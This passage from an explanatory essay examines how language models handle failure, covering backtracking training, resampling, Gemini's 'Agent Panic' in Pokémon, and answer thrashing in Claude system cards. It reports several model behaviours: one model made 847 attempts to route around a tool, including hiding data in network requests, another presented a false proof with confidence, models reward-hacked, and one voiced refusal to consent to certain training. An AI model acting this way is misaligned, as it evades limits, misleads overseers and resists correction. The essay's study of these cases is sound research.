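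*Preserve* mode leaves the backtrack command in the context, so the prefix does change. A third mode, *traced*, deletes the branch and inserts a short note with the reason for the failure, the first step of the abandoned branch and the step that went wrong. The note identifies what to avoid, but it also puts the model in another unfamiliar state, because learning to write a backtrack command does not teach a model how to continue after a note that the program wrote. Beresnev and colleagues therefore added artificial notes to the training data, each followed by a correct next step. On small Sudoku puzzles, models trained with these notes solved more than those trained without them.

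The full method did better than training only on correct solutions in every task tested. In the hidden graph task, a 0.6-billion-parameter model had to find a path through a network while seeing only the exits from its current position. A 4-billion-parameter model did the other tasks, including Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

| Task | Correct solutions only | With failed branches |
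|---|---|---|
| Hidden graph | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65% | 82% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, hardest puzzles | 48% | 66% |
| Blocksworld | 29.4% | 50.4% |

The largest gain came in the hidden graph, where failure was easiest to detect because the program displays a dead end as soon as the model reaches one. The model mainly has to learn where to return, and about 48% of its backtracks went to exactly the right step. In Blocksworld, every move can be legal while the plan makes no progress, and only 14% of backtracks went to exactly the right step. Backtracking also contributed to only about 11% of the Blocksworld tasks that this model alone solved, so most of the improvement there must have come from something else, perhaps the larger and more varied training data.

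Blocksworld also provides a limited test on unfamiliar problems, because the training tasks needed at most 16 moves and the test tasks up to about 40. Success fell as plans got longer, but the model trained with failed branches still succeeded more often. It also backtracked more on longer plans, and at 28 moves about half of its few successes involved backtracking.

After training, the model itself has to detect that a branch has failed, and the program checks only that the point to return to exists. Training requires an exact checker, which exists for puzzles but not for most writing, and exploring many branches takes a lot of compute. Deleting a failed branch also removes only its text. If an agent has already sent an email, removing that step from the context does not unsend it and may leave the agent unaware that it sent the email.

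### Learning the form of recovery

A model can backtrack often without recovering. The model that Beresnev and colleagues started from averaged 114 backtracks per Blocksworld task before they trained it, and it solved none of the tasks. On Sudoku, three rounds of training on failed branches instead of one made the models better at choosing where to return but not at continuing from there, and usually lowered the share of puzzles solved.

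McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on synthetic examples of self-correction and then steered its activations towards unrelated topics. The model restarted its answers more often than it had before fine-tuning, but the restarts were no more likely to improve the answer. In their other experiments, instructing a model to monitor itself had much the same effect. The result suggests that training a model to imitate corrections may not teach it to recover, but they tried only one training recipe, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning can't.

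The reward may explain why Kim and colleagues had more success. Their model was rewarded only for reaching the right answer from a bad start, not for writing "wait", whereas imitation directly rewards the wording of a correction. But the two experiments used different models and different disturbances, so a fair test would apply both kinds of training to the same model.

### Letting a program remove the text

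A separate program can decide when to go back, so the model does not have to detect anything. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) uses such a program during reinforcement learning. The program divides an answer into segments of, for example, 1,024 tokens and scores each one by its average entropy, how sharply the entropy fluctuates and how high it peaks. If the score is well above that of other answers to the same question, the program erases the segment and samples a new one from the same prefix. It does this up to five times, accepting higher scores with each attempt, and then keeps whatever the model has written.

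The evidence for this method is weaker than its headline figures suggest. Wang and colleagues report relative improvements of 5.3% for a model with 4 billion parameters and 6.5% for one with 8 billion. The 5.3% improvement is 2.9 percentage points, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks. The 6.5% improvement is over a rival method called SAPO, but another rival, DAPO, did better than SAPO at that size, and the gain over DAPO is 2.4 points. When the program could erase each segment only once, the larger model averaged 56.1%, against 56.0% for DAPO. Much of the advantage may therefore come from the extra sampling, which the main comparison does not control for.

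One result suggests that it matters which segments the program erases. When Wang and colleagues removed average entropy from the score, the smaller model lost its whole advantage over SAPO. But like the entropy-based detectors described earlier, the program would miss confident mistakes and repetition loops.

A program can also wait until the answer is finished and then go back to an earlier point. The context trimming described earlier removes text according to its age, but here the program has to choose where to cut. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) first measured how much this choice matters. They cut failed Qwen3-4B answers to 2026 AIME problems at ten evenly spaced points each and sampled 16 continuations from every cut. In the answers they plot, continuations from early cuts were often correct, but after some point the success rate dropped sharply and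 stayed low.

To choose where to cut a new answer, the researchers trained a 130,000-parameter network that reads the activations of a small, frozen language model. For each failed answer in the training set, they tried up to eight paragraph breaks and sampled eight continuations from each. They rewarded the network for choosing breaks that led to correct results, so nobody had to label where the mistake was.

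Inserting "wait", an instruction or the word "turtle" into the model's own reply at the cut made little difference. But closing the reply and putting the same text in a new user message raised the success rate considerably, and an empty user message also helped. This fits Tsui's finding that models correct an error more readily when it appears in a user's message than in their own reply.

The user message may work by prompting the model to start a new attempt rather than repair the old one. In one published example, the model was 17% of the way through a geometry problem. With no instruction, it kept rechecking the same facts. When the instruction appeared inside its own reply, it went back to rechecking them. After the user message, it restarted the problem and found the right answer.

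Across four models and six mathematics benchmarks, cutting and redirecting raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 55.3%. But the experiment limited each answer to 8,192 tokens, including the part the program kept, and the inserted message was "Resolve this concisely." Many of the original answers probably failed because they ran out of tokens. A DeepSeek model gained the most, about 30 points, but its new turn began with an empty reasoning block, which probably kept it from starting another long chain of thought. When Jeon and colleagues tripled the limit, the advantage disappeared for two of three models and fell to 7 points for the DeepSeek model. The method seems to help mainly with reasoning that goes on too long, and there is less evidence that it corrects false steps.

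Detecting the failures added little to accuracy. A second small network reliably identified which finished answers were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.96. Yet average accuracy was 55.3% with this network, 55.9% with perfect detection, and 55.2% when the program redid every answer. Redoing correct answers must therefore have done little net harm, and the detector mainly saved computation. In a timing test with one model on one benchmark, the whole procedure took 15% less time than generating 32 separate answers.

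Both networks also worked on graduate-level science questions without retraining, raising accuracy by 13 to 19 points. A cut-choosing network trained on one model's failures worked almost as well on another model's. However, these tests used the same tight token limit, so the failures in the new subject may also have been answers that ran out of tokens before reaching a conclusion.

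## What "notices", "panics" and "tries to escape" can mean

People often say that a model in a bad state "noticed" its mistake, "panicked", or "tried to escape". Each description can be a modest claim that an experiment could check, or a larger claim about what goes on inside the model.

| Word | What an observer sees | Weakest measurable claim | Stronger claim it suggests | Experiment that would separate them |
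|---|---|---|---|---|
| "notices" | The model writes "wait, that's wrong" | A signal or behaviour differs reliably between altered and unaltered prefixes | The model represents what is wrong and acts on it | Plant several kinds of error, find the signal, then change the signal and see whether the corrections change |
| "panics" | Urgent, repetitive text and poor decisions | Performance drops in threatening situations | A fear-like internal state causes the drop | Vary the threat while the task stays the same, then vary the internal state alone |
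| "tries to escape" | Repeated actions that could end the bad state | Actions change after failure so as to restore the task, whatever the obstacle | The model keeps a goal and chooses actions that serve it | Block each way out that the model finds, and compare its search with random choice |

Even the weakest claim that a model "notices" a problem needs a comparison with cases where nothing is wrong, because the model might write "wait" just as often in those. The claim also has to include what the model noticed. For example, the steered Llama model described earlier may have noticed that its answer was off topic without noticing the interference.

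### "Agent Panic" in a video game

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) has an appendix about Gemini Plays Pokémon. In this project Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google, connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to the game Pokémon Blue. The player explores towns and caves with a small party of creatures, whose health and "power points" (the number of times they can still use their moves) run down in battle. Zhang's software gave the model data from the game's memory, a map of the explored areas and a route-planning tool called pathfinder, which was a second copy of Gemini with its own instructions.

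When the party's health or power points were low, the model's reasoning kept returning to the need to heal or to leave the cave. Google calls this "Agent Panic" and describes the model as simulating panic. Google also reports that the behaviour seemed to accompany visibly worse reasoning, such as when the model stopped using its pathfinder tool for whole stretches of play. This behaviour happened often enough that viewers of the live stream learned to recognise it.

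Google gives no count of these episodes, no comparison with similar stretches when the party was healthy, and no measurement of the model's activations. The correlation has several ordinary explanations. Health tends to run low deep inside caves, where finding a route is hardest. Repeated talk of healing may also have led to more of it, because the software kept the model's recent actions and summaries of older ones in its context, including its own urgent text. Zhang was also still adjusting the software during the run, according to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, so conditions were not constant. Press coverage left out these uncertainties. NDTV reported that Gemini "resorts to panic" and that this made its reasoning worse.

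A video game makes the missing experiment fairly easy. A researcher could save the game at one point in a cave, load it many times with the party's health set high or low, and record whether the model calls pathfinder in the next 50 turns. In a third condition, the researcher would keep health low but delete the model's urgent sentences from the context. Suppose the model called pathfinder in 80% of runs with a healthy party, 40% with a weak one, and 75% with a weak one after the deletion. Low health would then cause a drop of 40 percentage points, 35 of which would depend on the model rereading its own text. To test for a fear-like state, the researcher would need to steer the relevant activations while the party was healthy and check whether pathfinder calls fell.

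### Trying, repeating and announcing

The same appendix describes Gemini escaping a trap. On one road in the game, a slope pushes the player south, and because Zhang's software sent button presses slowly, the player could not walk out of two squares. Gemini landed on one of them. For four hours it tried various movements, an item called Escape Rope and a move called Dig, none of which worked there. It then escaped with Fly, a move that carries the player to a town visited earlier. Google points out that the trap can't occur in the ordinary game, so the model can't have copied the solution from its training data.

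The model changed its actions after failing and eventually resumed the task, so "tried to escape" fits better here than it would for a repetition loop. But one success is weak evidence of a directed search. If the game offered ten plausible actions and one of them worked, a player who chose at random and never repeated a failure would need 5.5 attempts on average. A stronger test would use several traps with different exits and compare the model with that random player.

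A model can also persist in pursuing the wrong goal. At several points, Gemini spent many hours looking for an item called Tea to give to a thirsty guard. A later remake of the game requires this item, but the original doesn't contain it. Google calls it "context poisoning" when false information gets into the model's stored goals and summaries, where it can take a long time to undo. An observer of either episode would have seen hours of attempts to get past an obstacle, but the search for Tea could not have restored the task, however much the attempts varied.

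Anthropic reports a longer search in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on a new model's tests). The model needed a command-line tool to answer a simple question, but the tool returned no output. Across 847 attempts, the model tried writing the output into file names, opening network ports and hiding data in requests for internet addresses. These are different ways around the same obstacle, so "tried" is a fair word even though they all failed.

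In another example, a model was asked to prove an inequality that can't be proved. It wrote that it was giving up, but continued and went through 56 versions of one approach, setting the free variables to zero. It finally presented an incorrect proof with apparent confidence. Saying that the model "tried" adds little to saying that it "continued", since the approach hardly changed and could not have solved the original problem.

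A model can also write that it is leaving a bad state and then stay in it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes reasoning from a coding task where the model had to choose which local addresses a program should accept. It wrote that its decision was final about half a dozen times, reopened it each time, swore, and ended with the choice it had started from. Counting those statements as escapes would give several, although the model settled the decision only at the end.

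### Answer thrashing

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes *answer thrashing*, where a model's reasoning switches back and forth between two answers, often with apparent distress. In the published example, from training, the model had to find the area of a triangle. It repeatedly worked out that the area was 24 and then wrote 48. It wrote that it kept typing 48 by accident, apologised, switched to capital letters, suggested that a demon had possessed it, and gave 48 as its final answer.

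The correct area was 24, but the answer key contained 48, so training had rewarded the model for the wrong number. Anthropic's researchers looked for traces of this in the activations using an attribution graph, which maps the internal features that contributed to an output. They traced the answer back to a feature that promotes "48" and was already active while the model read the problem. They also used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. For one token in the problem, it described a classic geometry question with the standard answer 48. The model therefore probably had the wrong answer available before it calculated anything.

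Wrong answer keys only partly explain thrashing. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic also found it in other situations, including over variable names in code. Anthropic now suggests that memorised sequences in general can cause thrashing. A wrong key is one way to make a model memorise something that conflicts with its reasoning.

The triangle example shows that a model can report an error without recovering from it. The model correctly stated that it kept writing 48, yet it still gave 48 as its final answer. Its explanations for the error, an accident and a demon, were both wrong. Even the correct statement isn't evidence of introspection by the standards described earlier, because anyone who read the transcript could have made it.

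Anthropic writes that in such cases the model intends to say one word but outputs another. "Intends" can also be made testable. If the memorised number overrides the result the model would otherwise give, suppressing the "48" feature should make the model write 24 and stop writing complaints. Changing the triangle's measurements so that the memorised answer no longer fits the problem should have a similar effect.

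A further test would measure the probability of 48 at each attempt, to show whether the model's protests make any difference. If that probability stayed at 0.9 whatever the model had written before, the model would still produce 24 within ten attempts in 65% of cases, by chance. If the protests help, the probability should fall from one attempt to the next, and if each wrong answer makes another more likely, it should rise.

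Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in around 0.01% of transcripts from Mythos Preview's training, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6's, which implies roughly 0.03% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the correct output in the text a user would see, though Anthropic gives no exact rate. Occasionally it returned an empty answer instead. Anthropic did not observe this kind of distress in ordinary trial use of Opus 4.6 and expects thrashing to be very rare outside training.

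Anthropic's later findings cover expressed frustration and distress, a much broader category than thrashing. A language model judged the tone of training transcripts and classed 22% of Opus 4.8's as frustrated, compared with 18% of Opus 4.7's. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, frustrated outbursts were common early in the post-training of Mythos 5 and declined later. Their root cause is uncertain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, reports slightly less expressed distress in post-training than in other recent models. None of these findings shows whether thrashing itself became rarer, because a model can express frustration without switching between two answers.

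### What emotion-related features can show

Text alone can't show whether a model that writes in capital letters differs internally from one that calmly makes the same mistake. Anthropic therefore looked for features in Opus 4.6 that seemed to represent emotions. A feature associated with panic and anxiety was active during thrashing. It was also active in many long chains of thought that expressed no distress, and in about 0.5% of all reinforcement learning episodes.

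If an estimated 0.03% of episodes contain thrashing and 0.5% activate the panic feature, at most about one in 15 of the episodes with an active feature can contain thrashing, so the feature is not specific to thrashing. It also activates without distressed words, so it doesn't just detect those words. It might represent something like anxiety, or something less emotional that often accompanies anxiety in human writing, such as a problem that stays unsolved.

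A feature related to frustration was active in some thrashing episodes and when the model got stuck on an integral. After another approach showed only that the integral equals itself, the model wrote a complaint in capitals and then called the integral's symmetry "amazing". Someone reading only the text might have called the model frustrated or delighted.

Anthropic measured activation along directions that correspond to named emotions, averaged over 40 examples of thrashing in Mythos Preview. Activation for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. "Safe", "content" and "calm" showed the opposite pattern. Because these changes began before the model started to protest, they are less likely to be a response to its own angry words.

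However, "stubborn" and "obstinate" describe persistence as much as feeling, so a signal for "the same thing happened again" might also raise them. To separate these possibilities, researchers could measure the same directions in calm transcripts with as many repeated mistakes, and in angry passages that other people wrote and the model only reads.

Anthropic urges caution for a similar reason. It has evidence that these emotion representations influence what models do, but notes in the Opus 4.8 card that they also respond to surface wording and context. It uses messages from distressed users as a comparison when measuring these representations, so a high reading doesn't by itself show whose emotion the model is representing.

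Language models plausibly form representations of emotions because these help them predict human writing. As Anthropic points out in its research on emotion concepts, an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one. Post-training then teaches the model to play an assistant. Developers can't specify how this character should behave in every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about people. An assistant that keeps failing might then write and act like a frustrated person.

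Researchers can test whether a model's representation of desperation affects its behaviour, as desperation does in people. In some Mythos Preview episodes, the direction for "desperate" was elevated before the model did something undesirable, such as reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Repeated failure could have caused both the elevation and the behaviour. To check, researchers could compare episodes with the same number of failures, steering the direction up in some and down in others, and counting the reward hacks. A clear difference would show that the representation affects behaviour.

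Finding that a representation of desperation changes a model's behaviour would not show that the model feels anything. The representation could have this effect with or without any accompanying experience, just as a novelist can work out what a desperate character would do without being desperate. To infer experience from activations, researchers would need a theory of which physical or computational processes produce experience, and they have not agreed on one.

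### A base model that "realises" what it is

"Realises" is a stronger word than "notices". People on forums use it when a base model, which has had pretraining but no post-training, unexpectedly starts writing about the possibility that a machine is producing the text. One hypothesis starts from the fact that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Suppose a base model continues "The prime factors of 8,633 are" with 83 and 107. Their product ends in 1, not 3, so they must be wrong. (The correct factors are 89 and 97.) A capable model could detect the error as soon as it had written it.

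The same problem can arise in less obvious ways. A scientific paper opens with a summary, which people usually write after the research. A base model has to write the summary first, and may then fail to produce results that match it. On this hypothesis, such failures make the text look less like human writing and more like the machine-written text in the training data. Some of that text is about being a machine, so the model begins to write about being one too.

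None of this requires self-knowledge, because a predictor that only guesses what kind of document it is continuing would behave like this too. Let P(AI | x) be the model's estimate, after prefix x, that a machine wrote the document. Let a be the share of machine-written documents that go on to mention being a machine, and h the share of human-written ones. The probability of such a remark is then

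P(remark | x) = P(AI | x) · a + (1 − P(AI | x)) · h

Suppose the estimated probability that the text is machine-written starts at 1%, and that the probability of a remark is 2% in machine-written text (a) and 0.05% in human-written text (h). The overall probability of a remark is then about 0.07%. If the model makes an error that is 20 times as common in machine-written text as in human-written text, the estimate rises to 17% and the probability of a remark to about 0.38%, more than five times as high. A remark would be further evidence of machine authorship, so more remarks could follow.

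As in the earlier argument about powerful agents, a model whose next-token probabilities were all correct would not drift in this direction on average. So the hypothesis depends on a systematic gap between what a model can write and what it can check.

An experiment could test whether the model is imitating machine-written text or recognising a failure as its own.

| Comparison | If the model imitates machine text | If the model recognises its own failure |
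|---|---|---|
| After errors typical of machines, compared with errors typical of people | More remarks | More remarks |
| After the model's own errors, compared with similar errors by another model | No difference | More remarks after its own |
| In a base model that has never trained on machine-written text | Few or no remarks | Remarks still appear |

Both explanations also predict more remarks after errors the model can easily check than after equally serious errors it can't. The last row of the table is the hardest to test, because a model could instead be imitating the many stories people have written about talking computers.

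There is little evidence for recognition in base models so far. In the entropy experiments described earlier, the pretrained version of OLMo-3 was about equally confident on its own text and on other models' text. Those texts were ordinary answers, though, and the hypothesis is about obvious failures.

### Arguments over the words

The best argument for describing models with words for mental states is that these words predict behaviour. Viewers who recognised Gemini's "panic" could expect more talk of healing and less use of pathfinder. Anthropic sometimes used signs of negative emotion to find and fix badly framed training tasks, which would be harder if it dismissed every outburst as meaningless text. By this standard, a word has to predict behaviour better than the facts that prompted its use. For example, "desperate" has to predict reward hacking better than a count of failed attempts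 does.

The opposing argument is that models learned these phrases from people, so we can't infer feelings from them as we would if a person had written them. Someone who keeps mistyping a number might well write in capitals, and a model can continue that pattern because it is likely. An experimenter could test how much this explains by giving a model a transcript of repeated errors on a problem whose answer it hasn't memorised. If the model protests just as strongly, the protests come from the text, not from an internal conflict.

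Calm and careful statements raise the same difficulty. Mythos Preview often says that it doesn't know what it is or whether it has experiences. When Anthropic estimated which training examples had most influenced such answers, it often found material about uncertainty over model consciousness. The answers varied and drew on several kinds of data, so the model was not just repeating a script. Still, Anthropic considers the hedging excessive and in some cases performative. Newer models also warn about their own testimony. Claude Opus 5 often says that it can't introspect reliably, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, and Mythos 5.1 often says that its positive answers may merely reflect its training. These warnings are sensible, but they could also be products of training.

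A third position is that model welfare is an open question that already affects how developers should act. Anthropic is unsure whether the concept of welfare applies to its models but considers it possible. If it does, training a model to stop expressing distress could hide a problem without solving it, and would also destroy evidence. Anthropic did not penalise expressions of uncertainty or frustration in Opus 4.8's reasoning during training, and both declined anyway. It concludes that the underlying states became less common. This inference is reasonable but not certain, since training might discourage long outbursts simply because they don't help to solve problems. Measuring the emotion-related features over the same period would help to check it.

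It is also unclear whether developers should remove such states. If a model does have negative internal states after a failure, Anthropic would like the model to express them, and the company suggests in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card that some of these responses may be appropriate. A signal that something has gone wrong can also help the model, which might otherwise persist with a hopeless approach.

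Some measures make sense whichever position is right. In interviews, Opus 4.8 said it would not consent to reinforcement learning on tasks that developers know are broken if this might cause distress or change its values. Correcting a wrong answer key is useful whether or not that statement is reliable testimony, because it prevents a model from memorising a false answer and may also prevent an outburst.

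Purely mechanical language can also mislead. "The model produced likely tokens" is true of answer thrashing, a repetition loop and a correct proof, so it explains none of them. A more specific mechanical explanation can still be incomplete, as when Anthropic first attributed thrashing to wrong answer keys.

Mechanical wording can hide the difference between detection and chance. Suppose two models each write "something is wrong" in 30 of 100 runs that contain a planted error. The first also writes it in 30 of 100 runs without an error, and the second in none. Both fit the description "the model writes this phrase with a probability of 0.3 after an error", but only the second detects the error in any sense. If the second model's remarks were unrelated to the errors, the chance of all 30 falling in the runs with errors would be less than one in a billion.

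The steered Llama model is a real example of such a contrast, because it restarted some of its off-topic answers but none of its ordinary ones. It had presumably learned the word "wait" from human writing, but that was true in both conditions, so it can't explain the difference.
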